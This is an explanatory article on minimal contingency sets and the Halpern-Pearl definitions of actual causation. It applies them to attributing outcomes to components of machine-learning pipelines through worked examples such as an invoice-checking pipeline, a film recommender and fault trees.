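# Minimal contingency sets: attributing an outcome to the parts of a machine-learning pipeline

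## Why switching off one part at a time can miss a cause

A machine-learning pipeline is a series of software steps, including at least one trained model, that turns an input into a result. For example, it might turn a scanned invoice into a payment or a viewing history into a list of recommended films. When a result is disputed, someone has to work out which part of the pipeline caused it. Switching the parts off one at a time to see what changes works badly when parts overlap, because another part may do the job of the missing one. A minimal contingency set addresses this problem. It is a set of changes to the other parts, none of them unnecessary, that preserves the result but makes it depend on the part being tested. The idea comes from the theory of actual causation, which philosophers and computer scientists developed to determine what caused a particular event. Researchers now apply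 it to neural networks, recommender systems and groups of AI agents.

Here, a component is any part of a pipeline that somebody can switch off or set to another value. It can be as large as a search engine or as small as an attention head, a unit inside a language model that carries information from one word to another. Settings, training examples and messages between software agents are also components. Auditors often call such a part a control. An outcome is a yes-or-no statement about what the pipeline did on one occasion. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for auditing teams of AI agents and robots, the operator declares that statement, and so can use the same method to examine an injury (did the robot come closer to a worker than the safety threshold allows?) or a ruined batch of goods.

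Ablating a component means switching it off or replacing its output. In a single ablation, the experimenter does this to one component, lets the rest run as usual, and records whether the outcome changes. In a neural network, this means replacing the component's internal value. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) lists the usual replacements: zero, the component's average value over a sample of text, or the value it takes on some other input. Using a value from another input is called activation patching. In Mueller's example, "is" should follow "The manager" and "are" should follow "The managers". The experimenter runs the model on the plural version, copies one component's value into a run on the singular version, and measures how far the model's predictions shift from "is" towards "are".

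Switching off one part at a time applies an old idea about causation. David Hume wrote in 1748 that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. Lawyers call this the but-for test, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) described in the employment case *Bostock v. Clayton County* as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A component is a but-for cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. An outcome can have several but-for causes, as in the Court's example of a collision in which one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn. Each lapse is a but-for cause of the collision.

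If switching off one part changes the outcome, we can safely call that part a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of the leading formal definition of an actual cause and proves that such a part, known as a but-for cause, counts as a cause under all of them. The test is unreliable only when the outcome stays the same, because the part may still be a cause.

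### One outcome and the average

Halpern also distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about one event, such as "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year". The first doesn't determine whether the second is true. This distinction is easy to overlook in machine learning, where most measurements are averages. A component can matter a great deal over a month of traffic but have had nothing to do with a particular failure.

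*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented bank that checks an applicant's credit score only if the applicant is a man and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. The but-for test identifies neither her gender nor her credit as a cause, because a man with the same score would have failed the credit check, and a woman with a better score would still have been rejected without one. SHAP, a popular method that scores each input by its average contribution to a prediction, tends to divide the responsibility about evenly between the two, even though the bank never looked at Alice's credit score, so it can hardly explain this refusal. Average treatment effects, the standard measure in experiments, have a related weakness because they let a change spread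 through every downstream path, whether or not that path was active in Alice's case.

### The invoice pipeline

A small example brings out the problem in a form that is easy to check by hand. A company pays its suppliers through a pipeline with four components:

- A, a rule check, which holds any invoice whose electronic form gives a quantity above a preset limit.
- B, a document reader, a trained model that extracts the quantity from the scanned page.
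- C, a comparator, which sets B's reading beside the delivery note and holds the invoice if they differ. Without a reading from B it has nothing to compare.
- D, a currency formatter, which writes the amount in the right form for the bank.

A supplier bills for 1,200 units after delivering 120. The pipeline stops such an invoice if A is on, or if B and C are both on. All four components are on, so the pipeline stops this invoice. To find out which components caused this, the auditor runs the single ablations.

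| Component switched off | What still catches the fault | Invoice stopped? | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, and B with C | Yes | (baseline) |
| A, rule check | B with C | Yes | 0 |
| B, document reader | A | Yes | 0 |
| C, comparator | A | Yes | 0 |
| D, currency formatter | A, and B with C | Yes | 0 |

Switching off one component at a time gives a zero in the last column for every component, so it can't distinguish redundant components from irrelevant ones. A, B and C are redundant, because the company pays for 1,080 units it never received if A is switched off together with either B or C. The formatter, D, is irrelevant, because switching it on or off makes no difference to whether the pipeline stops the invoice in any of the eight on-off combinations of the other three components.

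This is a practical hazard as well as a logical one. One team could retire the rule check and another the document reader, each based on that part's row in the table. A sound experiment would support each decision, but the pipeline would lose both parts.

Real pipelines produce the same pattern. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a film recommender in which nine retrieval routes each nominate up to 200 titles, a formula merges the nominations into a shortlist of 200, and a ranking model displays the top ten. For one user, *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th, so it was not shown. One route, SimpleX-I2I, had never nominated the film, and disabling that route alone left the film in 15th place. Disabling three other routes also left it outside the top ten, but disabling SimpleX-I2I along with them lifted it to sixth. SimpleX-I2I had been supporting rival films, and when it alone was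 off, the other routes still gave those films enough support to keep *Mary Poppins* out of the top ten.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise on 258,809 cases from three datasets, with three ways of combining the routes. They counted a component as responsible if the others could be changed, without altering the outcome, so that the outcome then depended on it. Single ablation found between 0.36% and 7.45% of the responsible components. In 89.80% to 97.56% of the cases where an item had failed to appear, no combination of switch-offs could bring it in, so zero was the correct answer for every component. But an auditor could not identify the other cases from single ablations. The miss rate is probably near the high end of what one should expect, since nine routes that search the same catalogue overlap heavily by design. Single ablation would miss much less in a pipeline whose parts do distinct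 jobs.

Li and colleagues also computed Shapley values, which average the difference a component makes over all the orders in which the components could be switched off. For items that failed to appear, these scores correlated strongly with the degree of responsibility (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94). But in the cases that had a responsible component, the top-scoring component was responsible only 25.26% to 60.52% of the time. A Shapley value includes combinations in which the item has already appeared in the list, and a component's effect in those combinations has no bearing on why the item was missing.

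### Overdetermination and preemption

A cause can fail the but-for test in two ways, which call for different treatment. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates one of them, overdetermination, with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. If only one had been absent, the other would still have started the fire, so by the but-for test neither is a cause and the fire has none. If the wood had been so wet that it took both to start the fire, each would have passed the test. The events and the fire are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether one event is enough or both are needed.

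Overdetermination means that two or more components are each sufficient for the outcome, so removing any one of them does not change it. (In the invoice pipeline, one of the two sufficient "components" is a pair, B with C.) *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines the term more abstractly: overdetermination occurs whenever a theory of causality counts something as a cause even though it fails the but-for test. Anyone who relies on single ablation alone is treating the but-for test as the whole theory, and under that theory overdetermination cannot arise and the forest fire has no causes.

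In preemption, one component produces the outcome before a backup can, but the backup would have produced it otherwise. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a well-aimed rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's hits nothing. Most people would call Suzy's throw the cause and Billy's not. Under the but-for test, neither throw is a cause, because if either one were removed, the other would still shatter the bottle. Alice's refusal has the same structure, because the rule about gender prevented a credit check that she would have failed.

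Mueller suggests that ordinary ablation would find the component that acted and miss only the backup. This seems too optimistic for a yes-or-no outcome. If Suzy's throw is removed, the backup throw still breaks the bottle, so her throw also scores zero. The suggestion can hold when the output is a number and the backup compensates for only part of the removed component's effect.

The invoice pipeline's outcome is overdetermined if the rule check and the comparator run in parallel and both flag the invoice. If the pipeline instead halts as soon as the rule check flags it, the comparator never runs, and the case is one of preemption. Single ablations would give the same results in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of what each component did.

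### Structural causal models

To go further an auditor needs a way of writing down what depends on what. A structural causal model does this with variables and equations. Some variables, the exogenous ones, get their values from outside the model; a full set of those values is a context, written u. The rest are endogenous, and each has an equation that computes it from other variables. For the invoice pipeline, let A, B, C and D equal 1 when the component is on and 0 when it is off, and let S equal 1 when the pipeline stops the invoice. The context fixes that this invoice is faulty and that all four switches are on. The equation for S is

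S = A ∨ (B ∧ C),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". D does not appear in it. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language: changing A can change S, but forcing S to some value does nothing to A. As long as no variable depends on itself through a loop, the context settles every value in the model.

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. In the model M, the intervention A ← 0 forces the rule check off. Halpern writes (M, u) ⊨ [A ← 0](S = 1) for the claim that, in context u, S would still be 1 after that intervention, which is the second row of the table. Ablating the rule check and the reader together is written (M, u) ⊨ [A ← 0, B ← 0](S = 0).

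Let φ stand for the outcome. Then X = x is a but-for cause of φ if both actually hold and, for some other value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ, where ¬ means "not". Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, point out that this is the special case of their definition of an actual cause in which the experimenter holds no other variable fixed. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), which deals with faults in robot control models, describes activation patching in much the same way. It notes that the experimenter either leaves the other components as they are or fixes a set of paths in advance, and that a choice fixed in advance may hide causes that have backups.

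The verdict also depends on the context, meaning the facts of the particular case, even when the pipeline and its equation stay the same. In an example from Halpern's 2015 paper, a prisoner dies if one person loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third loads and fires a gun alone. The second person does not fire and the third does, so the third person's shot is a but-for cause of the death. The invoice equation has the same form. If the document reader had been off on the day of the faulty invoice, the rule check would have been a but-for cause of stopping it.

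Halpern argues that defining causes with a model that already contains causal equations is not circular, because the equations describe only what interventions would do, and people can often agree on that while disagreeing about what caused a given event. In software, an auditor can usually check an equation by rerunning the pipeline. The choice of variables is harder to check, and it limits which causes an audit can find. For example, if a model of the forest fire has no variable for oxygen, an audit that uses it cannot identify oxygen as a cause.

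With a model in hand, an auditor proceeds as follows.

1. Settle the conditions under which a change to other components counts as a valid contingency for the component under test.
2. Choose the components, decide what "off" means for each, and state the outcome as a yes-or-no question.
3. Run the single ablations. Accept every component that changes the outcome as a cause, and treat every zero as undecided.
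4. For each undecided component, search for the smallest set of other changes that makes the outcome depend on it. In a large network, where nobody can try every combination, look for hidden backups.
5. Separate the components that acted from those on standby.
6. Where the dispute concerns how somebody built the system, carry the test back to the training data and processing stages; where several agents took part, carry it along their messages.
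7. Grade each cause by the size of its smallest contingency set, and record which conclusions rest on the choices made in step 2.

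## What a minimal contingency set is

All four parts of the invoice pipeline scored zero under single ablation. To tell them apart, the auditor repeats each ablation after first changing something else. For example, when the document reader, B, is off, the pipeline still stops the invoice because the rule check, A, catches it. If the auditor then switches A off too, the company pays the invoice. The outcome therefore depends on A when B is off, so {B} is a contingency set for A.

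In general, a set of other components is a contingency set for a component X if it passes two tests: the outcome still holds when only those components are changed, and it fails when X is changed too. The set is minimal if removing any member stops it from being a contingency set, and smallest if no other contingency set for X has fewer members. The tests give the following results for the faulty invoice.

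| Component tested | Others switched off first | Result with the component on | Result with it off | Contingency set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rule check | B | Stopped | Paid | Yes |
| A, rule check | C | Stopped | Paid | Yes |
| A, rule check | B and C | Stopped | Paid | Yes, but not minimal |
| B, document reader | A | Stopped | Paid | Yes |
| B, document reader | C | Stopped | Stopped | No |
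| B, document reader | A and C | Paid | Paid | No |
| C, comparator | A | Stopped | Paid | Yes |
| D, currency formatter | Any of A, B, C | Stopped or paid | The same | No |

The two failures for B have opposite reasons. Switching off C leaves the rule check in place, so the reader still makes no difference. Switching off both A and C makes the company pay even with the reader on, so switching off the reader changes nothing. A contingency set must disable the backups without changing the outcome, so adding members to a working set can break it. The rule check has two minimal contingency sets, {B} and {C}. The reader and the comparator have one each, {A}, and the formatter has none.

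### The original and updated definitions

These two tests simplify a definition that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and revised in 2005. Halpern revised it again in 2015. The versions can give different results for the same pipeline, so auditors should state which one they use.

All three are used to test the claim that X = x caused the outcome φ in model M and context u, where X may be one component or several taken together.

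- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The components really had those settings, and the outcome really happened.
- AC2: φ depends on X in a suitable sense. Only this condition differs between versions.
- AC3: X is minimal. No proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, as Halpern points out, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

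In the original version, AC2 asks for a way of splitting the model's endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains X and whatever lies on the path from X to the outcome, and W contains the rest. There must be alternative settings x′ and w for which both of these hold:

(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*]φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

Here z\* denotes the actual values of the variables in Z. Part (a) is the but-for test, applied after changing W. Under part (b), the outcome must still occur when W is changed and X keeps its actual value, even if some of the variables along the path return to their actual values.

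The definition fails without that last requirement. In the version of the invoice pipeline that halts early, let F be 1 if the comparator flags the invoice and 0 otherwise. F was actually 0, because the comparator never ran. With A off, whether the company pays depends on the reader, so part (a) alone would make the reader a cause of the stop even though it contributed nothing to it. Part (b) rules this out, because the company pays when A is off, the reader is on, and F is set back to its actual value of 0. The same reasoning shows that Billy, whose rock never touched the bottle, is not a cause.

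The original definition still counted some idle parts as causes, as Mark Hopkins and Pearl showed in 2003 with the case of the prisoner and the loaded gun. In the invoice pipeline, suppose the comparator had been off that day, so that nothing used the reader's output and the rule check alone stopped the invoice. Under the contingency "A off, C on", the pipeline stops the invoice if the reader is on and pays it if the reader is off, so the original definition counts the reader as a cause. But the contingency creates a route from the reader to the outcome that did not exist that day.

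The 2005 update closes this gap by requiring the outcome to survive any part of the contingency as well as the whole:

(b, updated) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*]φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

In the example, the auditor carries out only the "A off" half and leaves the comparator off. The company pays even though the reader is on, so the contingency fails and the reader is no longer a cause.

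Under the original definition, a cause is always a single component, and people assumed this was still true after the repair. A few years later, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) showed that under the updated definition a cause can consist of two settings, neither of which is a cause alone. Such cases seem to be rare, and every example in the literature up to then had single causes.

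### Holding values instead of changing them

A harder problem was that both the original and the updated definitions still counted some things as causes that most people would not. For example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote, and the victim survives. Both definitions count the antidote as a cause of the survival, because survival depends on the antidote in the contingency where the assassin does add poison. An auditor using either definition would likewise have to count a malware filter as a cause of a clean inbox on a day when nobody sent any malware.

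Researchers had tried to repair such cases by ruling out far-fetched contingencies, or by adding variables to the model. Halpern found these repairs not always satisfactory and in 2015 took a simpler line, which was to stop changing the other variables at all. In the modified definition AC2 becomes:

(a, modified) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*]¬φ

where w\* is the set of values that the variables in W actually had. The auditor may freeze other variables where they were while changing X, and may do nothing else to them. Part (b) drops out, because setting X and W to the values they already have changes nothing, and the outcome then holds by AC1.

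Two different operations have therefore gone under the name "contingency". One changes other components to settings they did not have; the other holds them at the settings they did have. It saves a lot of confusion to call only the changed components a contingency set, and to call the held ones a witness. (Halpern uses "witness" more broadly, for the whole combination of W, its values and x′, in all three versions.)

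A witness is useful where something was about to step in. In the pipeline that halts early, the auditor switches off the rule check while holding F at 0, and the company pays, so the rule check is a cause on its own. Whether it is fair to hold a backup idle in this way is a matter of dispute. In the ordinary invoice pipeline, where both checks run, a witness achieves nothing. Freezing B and C at "on" while switching off A just leaves the invoice stopped. No single component passes, and the auditor has to change two at once:

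- Switching off A and B lets the payment through, and neither alone does, so {A, B} is a joint cause.
- Switching off A and C also lets it through, so {A, C} is another.
- Switching off B and C leaves A, so {B, C} is not a cause.
- Switching off A, B and C lets the payment through, but AC3 rules this set out because {A, B} was already enough.

| Version | What may happen to the other variables | What else must hold | Causes of the stop |
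|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2001 | They may take any values | The outcome survives the whole contingency | A; B; C |
| Updated, 2005 | They may take any values | The outcome survives every part of the contingency | A; B; C |
| Modified, 2015 | They stay at their actual values | Nothing further | A with B; A with C |

"The rule check was a cause" is closer to how people talk, but the joint verdict is more informative. It distinguishes a forest fire that needed both lightning and a match (two single causes) from one where either was enough (one joint cause). Under the older versions, both fires have the same two single causes. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to a part of a cause in the modified sense. The drawback of that reading is that it counts the antidote in the bodyguard example as a cause, since the antidote and the assassin's restraint are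 a cause together, even though the antidote is not one by itself.

The modified verdict also depends on which variables the auditor records. In one of Halpern's examples, extra variables record whether the forest fire was started by lightning only, by the match only, or by both. An auditor can do the same for the invoice, with variables for "only the rule check flagged it", "only the comparator flagged it" and "both did". If the auditor holds "only the comparator flagged it" at its actual value of 0 and switches off the rule check, the pipeline no longer stops the invoice, so the rule check is a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who includes such variables evidently cares how the outcome came about and not only whether it did. That seems right, but it also means that two auditors with different logs can correctly report a single cause and a joint cause for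 the same event.

### How the sizes correspond

In the invoice example, each minimal contingency set is a joint cause with one part removed. The joint causes are {A, B} and {A, C}. Removing A from each leaves {B} and {C}, the minimal contingency sets for A. Removing B from {A, B} leaves {A}, the minimal contingency set for B.

Half of this pattern holds in every model. Halpern proves that each part of a joint cause under the modified definition is a cause under the two older ones, and he does so by constructing the contingency. Suppose the joint cause has members X₁ through Xₙ. To show that X₁ is a cause, he changes X₂ through Xₙ and keeps any witness at its actual values. Changing X₁ as well prevents the outcome, because all n changes together do. If X₁ is left unchanged, the outcome must still occur; otherwise X₂ through Xₙ would have been enough without X₁, and AC3 would have excluded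 X₁ from the joint cause. Each member of a joint cause with n members therefore has a contingency set made up of the other n − 1. In an example from Chockler and Halpern's work on image classifiers, three arsonists each drop a match in a forest where one match is enough to start the fire. The three matches form one joint cause, so each has the other two as a contingency set.

The other half, that X and a minimal contingency set form a joint cause, holds for on-off components that do not affect one another, provided the auditor uses the updated definition. Under that definition, the outcome persists when any or all of the contingency set changes but X does not. If the set is minimal, the outcome also persists when X changes along with only some of the set's members. X and the whole set must therefore change together to end the outcome, which makes them a joint cause.

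This can fail when components have three or more settings. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the deaths are overdetermined, and the older definitions count each company as a cause, while the modified definition counts only the two together as a joint cause. If it takes 80, the larger company is a but-for cause. The smaller company is not a cause under the modified definition, whatever amounts the larger one could have dumped. Under the older definitions, the smaller company is a cause if the larger one could have dumped 50 kilograms, for example, but not if its only alternative to 100 was zero.

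Elections show the same sensitivity. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2, nobody who voted for B is a cause of A's victory. But if a third candidate, C, is on the ballot and gets no votes, the older definitions count B's two supporters as causes. They do so because if eight of A's voters moved to C, making it 9–2–8, A would only tie with C if one of B's supporters moved too. It is hard to accept that a vote for B helped cause A's win. Thresholds and sampling settings in a pipeline also have many possible values, so the modified definition is probably the safer choice for them.

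### Degree of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing, and a part with one backup counts the same as a part with fifty. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a graded measure based on the size of the smallest contingency set. If X = x is a cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before φ depends on X. If X = x is not a cause, the degree is 0. Only changed variables count towards k; holding a variable at its actual value costs nothing.

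Their main example is an election with eleven voters. Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0, so no single voter could have changed the result. If four voters switch to Mr. G, the score is 7–4, and a fifth voter still makes no difference, since switching would leave Mr. B ahead by 6–5. If five voters switch, the score is 6–5, and a sixth voter can change the result. So for each voter, k = 5 and the degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote had been 6–5, each of Mr. B's six supporters would have been decisive, with k = 0 and a degree of 1, while Mr. G's five supporters would have had a degree of 0.

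Under the modified definition, any six of the eleven unanimous voters form a joint cause, because Mr. B loses if six voters switch but not if fewer do. There are 462 such groups, too many to list usefully in a report, whereas "each voter, 1/6" fits on one line. This is a good practical reason to keep using contingency sets, even if one prefers the modified definition in principle.

In the invoice pipeline, A, B and C each have a degree of 1/2, and D has a degree of 0. Chockler and Halpern also interpret the degree as a measure of fault tolerance. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure, and if no component's degree exceeds 1/3, the system can lose any two components at once without failing.

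### Deleting rows from a database

Many applications need only a simpler definition. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) addresses how to explain surprising results from database queries, where the only change worth considering is deleting a row. For a database D and an answer a, a row t is a counterfactual cause if deleting t makes a disappear. It is an actual cause if there is a set Γ of other rows such that a survives in D − Γ but disappears when t is also deleted. The degree of responsibility of t is 1/(1 + |Γ|) for the smallest such Γ.

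This definition has no counterpart to part (b) of AC2 and doesn't need one for the queries it is applied to. These queries test only whether certain matching rows exist, so deleting rows can never create an answer. An answer that remains after all of Γ is deleted therefore also remains after any part of Γ is deleted.

Their example is a query to a film database for the genres of films directed by anyone called Burton. Somebody thinking of Tim Burton expects fantasy and horror and is puzzled to see "Musical". Three directors contribute to that result: Tim, with *Sweeney Todd*; David, with two films; and Humphrey, with three, including *Manon Lescaut*. Deleting David and Humphrey is enough to make "Musical" depend on *Sweeney Todd*, so that film's degree of responsibility is 1/3. Making it depend on *Manon Lescaut* takes four deletions (David, Tim, and the other two films by Humphrey), so that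 film's degree is 1/5.

*Manon Lescaut* also shows that a minimal contingency set is not always a smallest one. Deleting David's two films instead of David makes five deletions, one more than necessary. The set is still minimal, because restoring any one of the five rows brings back another route to "Musical". An auditor who stopped at this set and computed a degree from it would report 1/6 instead of 1/5.

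Meliou and colleagues also let the analyst declare some rows exogenous, which means they cannot be causes or members of a contingency set. This can change whether the remaining rows count as causes. Suppose the invoice company regards its rule check as a legal requirement and will not consider a pipeline without it. Then {A} can no longer serve as a contingency set for the reader or the comparator, so neither is a cause of the stop any more, even though the pipeline and the invoice are unchanged.

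To explain why an answer is missing, the analyst adds rows instead of removing them. The analyst first lists rows that might have been in the database. A contingency set for one of these rows is a group of the others that meets two conditions. The answer must still be missing after the analyst adds the group, and it must appear once the analyst also adds the row under test.

### Diagnosing faults

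Engineers independently developed much the same idea. Consistency-based diagnosis, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed in 1987, starts with a description of how each part of a device behaves when it is healthy and an observation that contradicts that description. A diagnosis is a set of parts such that assuming those parts are faulty and the rest are healthy removes the contradiction. A diagnosis is minimal if no part can be left out of it.

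*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) illustrates this with a circuit of two gates. An And-gate combines inputs a and b, and an Or-gate combines the result with a third input, c. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the output should be 1, but it is 0. Assuming that the Or-gate is faulty removes the contradiction. Assuming that only the And-gate is faulty does not, because c = 1 is enough to make a working Or-gate output 1. Assuming that both gates are faulty also removes the contradiction, but this diagnosis is not minimal.

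Bertossi then treats the contradiction between the description and the observation as the outcome, and a part being faulty as the change to test. The central result is that a part is an actual cause with minimal contingency set Γ if and only if it belongs to a minimal diagnosis Δ and Γ is Δ with that part removed. The Or-gate is a minimal diagnosis by itself, so its contingency set is empty and its degree of responsibility is 1. The And-gate belongs to no minimal diagnosis, so its degree is 0.

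For the invoice, the corresponding question is which components would have had to be off for the company to pay. The minimal answers are {A, B} and {A, C}, which are also the joint causes. An auditor can compute the list of minimal diagnoses once and read every component's contingency sets from it, instead of searching for contingencies one component at a time. For decades, researchers have developed algorithms for computing such lists.

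The proposition assumes that the description contains nothing about how faulty parts behave. Under that assumption, supposing that more parts are faulty can never bring the contradiction back. Real pipelines can violate the analogous assumption about switching parts off. In the film recommender, for example, disabling a route can help or hurt a film, so a larger set of switch-offs can undo what a smaller one did. The two tests at the start of this section are then too lenient. The auditor should also check that switching off any subset of the contingency set leaves the outcome in place, as the 2005 update requires.

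### Fault trees

Safety engineers in aerospace and nuclear power use fault trees, diagrams that break a system failure down into combinations of smaller failures joined by AND and OR. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, worked out what each of the three definitions amounts to in such a diagram. Their running example is the fish doorbell in Utrecht. An underwater camera shows fish waiting at a lock; members of the public watching online can ring a bell, and the lock operator can also watch the feed. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails (E), or if both the public (P) and the operator (O) fail to act:

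lock fails = E ∨ (P ∧ O)

This is the invoice equation with different letters. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that is enough to bring the system down, with no failure that could be left out. Here the minimal cut sets are {E} and {P, O}.

Now suppose all three failures happen. It would be natural to expect the cut sets to be the causes, but under the modified definition the joint causes are {E, P} and {E, O}. A cut set lists failures that would be enough to keep the lock shut. A joint cause lists failures that would all have to be absent for it to open. Caltais and colleagues show that one can get the second list with the tools for the first: delete everything that did not fail, swap every AND with an OR, and compute the minimal cut sets of the result. For the doorbell, the swapped tree is E ∧ (P ∨ O), whose minimal cut sets are indeed {E, P} and {E, O}. (One worked example in the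 paper gives {P, O} as the cause when all three fail. That does not fit the paper's own theorem, since with the electricity out the lock would stay shut anyway.)

The older definitions, the original and the updated, connect to cut sets more directly. If every failure in a minimal cut set occurred, each one is a single cause under both definitions. The converse holds if the diagram is a true tree, with no event feeding into two places.

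Caltais and colleagues also found that two diagrams with the same logic can yield different causes. Suppose the electricity and the public fail but the operator is at work. Under the original definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock staying shut if the model connects the basic failures directly to the lock. It is not a cause if the model includes the intermediate event "nobody raised the alert", which did not occur. The updated definition is less sensitive to such choices, but they can still affect its results. For the basic failures in a fault tree, the causes under the modified definition depend only on the logic. This is an advantage for software, where engineers regularly restructure code without changing what it computes.

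### INUS conditions and the NESS test

The idea of defining causes through sufficient sets is older than any of these definitions. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient, or INUS for short. The document reader is a cause in this sense. It is not enough to stop the invoice by itself, but it is a necessary part of the pair {B, C}, which is enough. The pair is unnecessary because the rule check would have stopped the invoice anyway.

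The legal counterpart is the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré originated and Richard Wright developed in detail. An event is a cause if it belongs to some set of events that all occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without it. For the invoice, the rule check qualifies through {A}, and the reader and the comparator qualify through {B, C}. The formatter does not qualify, because both sets are sufficient without it. Contingency sets gave the same results because letting the payment through requires breaking every sufficient set. Switching off A breaks {A}, and switching off either B or C breaks {B, C}.

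The NESS test is easier to explain to a court or a manager than AC2, and it would work just as well for a pipeline like this one. Its weakness is the word "sufficient". Halpern discusses a case where Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for Pamela's death, but the drinking alone does not, so Claire's poisoning passes the test even though it did not kill her. Wright adds the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death whether or not that condition holds, so adding it does not make the set any more sufficient. And if the condition belongs in the set, it is hard to say why "nobody gave her an antidote" does not.

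Structural equations can make "sufficient" precise because they specify what follows from what. Halpern used them this way in 2008 and built a version of the NESS test on the resulting definition. Causes under that version are always single, and it gives the same results as the Halpern-Pearl definition on every example in Halpern and Pearl's paper.

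## Choosing the components, the off state and the outcome

In the invoice pipeline, the rule check, the document reader and the comparator each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. This result depends on three choices made before any test: the pipeline has four components, a component that is off produces nothing, and the outcome is whether the pipeline stops the invoice. Changing any of these choices can turn a cause into a non-cause, even if the software and the invoice stay the same.

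### Dividing the pipeline into components

If the rule check and the reader run on one server, and the auditor treats that server as a single component, G, then switching G off disables both. The company then pays, so G is a but-for cause. The comparator is no longer a cause, because it mattered only when the rule check was off and the reader was on, and that combination can no longer occur.

| How the auditor divides the pipeline | Invoice stopped if | Degrees of responsibility |
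|---|---|---|
| Rule check, reader and comparator separate | A ∨ (B ∧ C) | A, B and C: 1/2 each |
| Rule check and reader merged into a server, G | G | G: 1; C: 0 |
| Reader and comparator merged into a scan check, E | A ∨ E | A and E: 1/2 each |
| Rule check split into two rules, either one enough | A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ (B ∧ C) | All four: 1/3 each |
| Rule check split into two steps that must both run | (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (B ∧ C) | All four: 1/2 each |

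Splitting a component into steps that must all run doesn't change the degrees, because disabling one step has the same effect as disabling them all. If the component is split into parallel parts instead, the contingency sets grow, because the auditor has to disable every part. A team that lists each of its rules as a separate component therefore lowers the degree of everything else in this pipeline. Degrees from two audits are comparable only if both auditors divided the pipeline in the same way.

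No division suits every purpose. The server is a single point of failure, and someone auditing only the four software components would miss it. But a manager deciding whether to retire the comparator needs the finer division.

### Verdicts relative to a set of variables

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective, because experiments can settle a model's equations but not the choice of variables. Asked about a serious car crash, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and each is correct in a suitable model.

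Some choices are still plainly bad. Things that can happen independently need separate variables. Suppose an incident log has one field, "caught by", with only two possible values, "rule check" and "comparator". The field can't record that both caught the invoice or that neither did, so in a model built on it, whether the invoice is stopped never depends on anything. A variable also needs enough values. If any push on a stuck door sets off the alarm but only a hard push opens it, the model must distinguish no push, a normal push and a hard one. Two variables also shouldn't be logically related. "The model flagged the invoice" and "the model flagged the invoice with high confidence" don't belong in the same model, because no intervention could produce a confident flag without a flag.

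More troublingly, Halpern (2014) proves in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that adding detail to a model can reverse a verdict again and again. Suppose the auditor adds a setting, X, to the model containing the irrelevant currency formatter, D. X is normally 1, but if it were 0 and the formatter were off, the pipeline would release every invoice it had held. While X stays at 1, the original components relate to each other exactly as before. But under the updated definition, changing X to 0 makes the stop depend on the formatter, so the formatter becomes a cause. Another variable can cancel the effect of X and make the formatter a non-cause again, and Halpern's construction can continue these reversals indefinitely.

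The trick depends on giving X an abnormal value. Halpern shows that if the auditor rules out contingencies in which an added variable departs from its own equation, added detail can no longer turn a single non-cause into a cause. It can still turn a cause into a non-cause, as when Billy's throw stops counting as a cause once the model records whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern concedes that the restriction is a strong assumption, but for an auditor it amounts to a reasonable demand that anyone who relies on an unusual setting explain how it could have come about.

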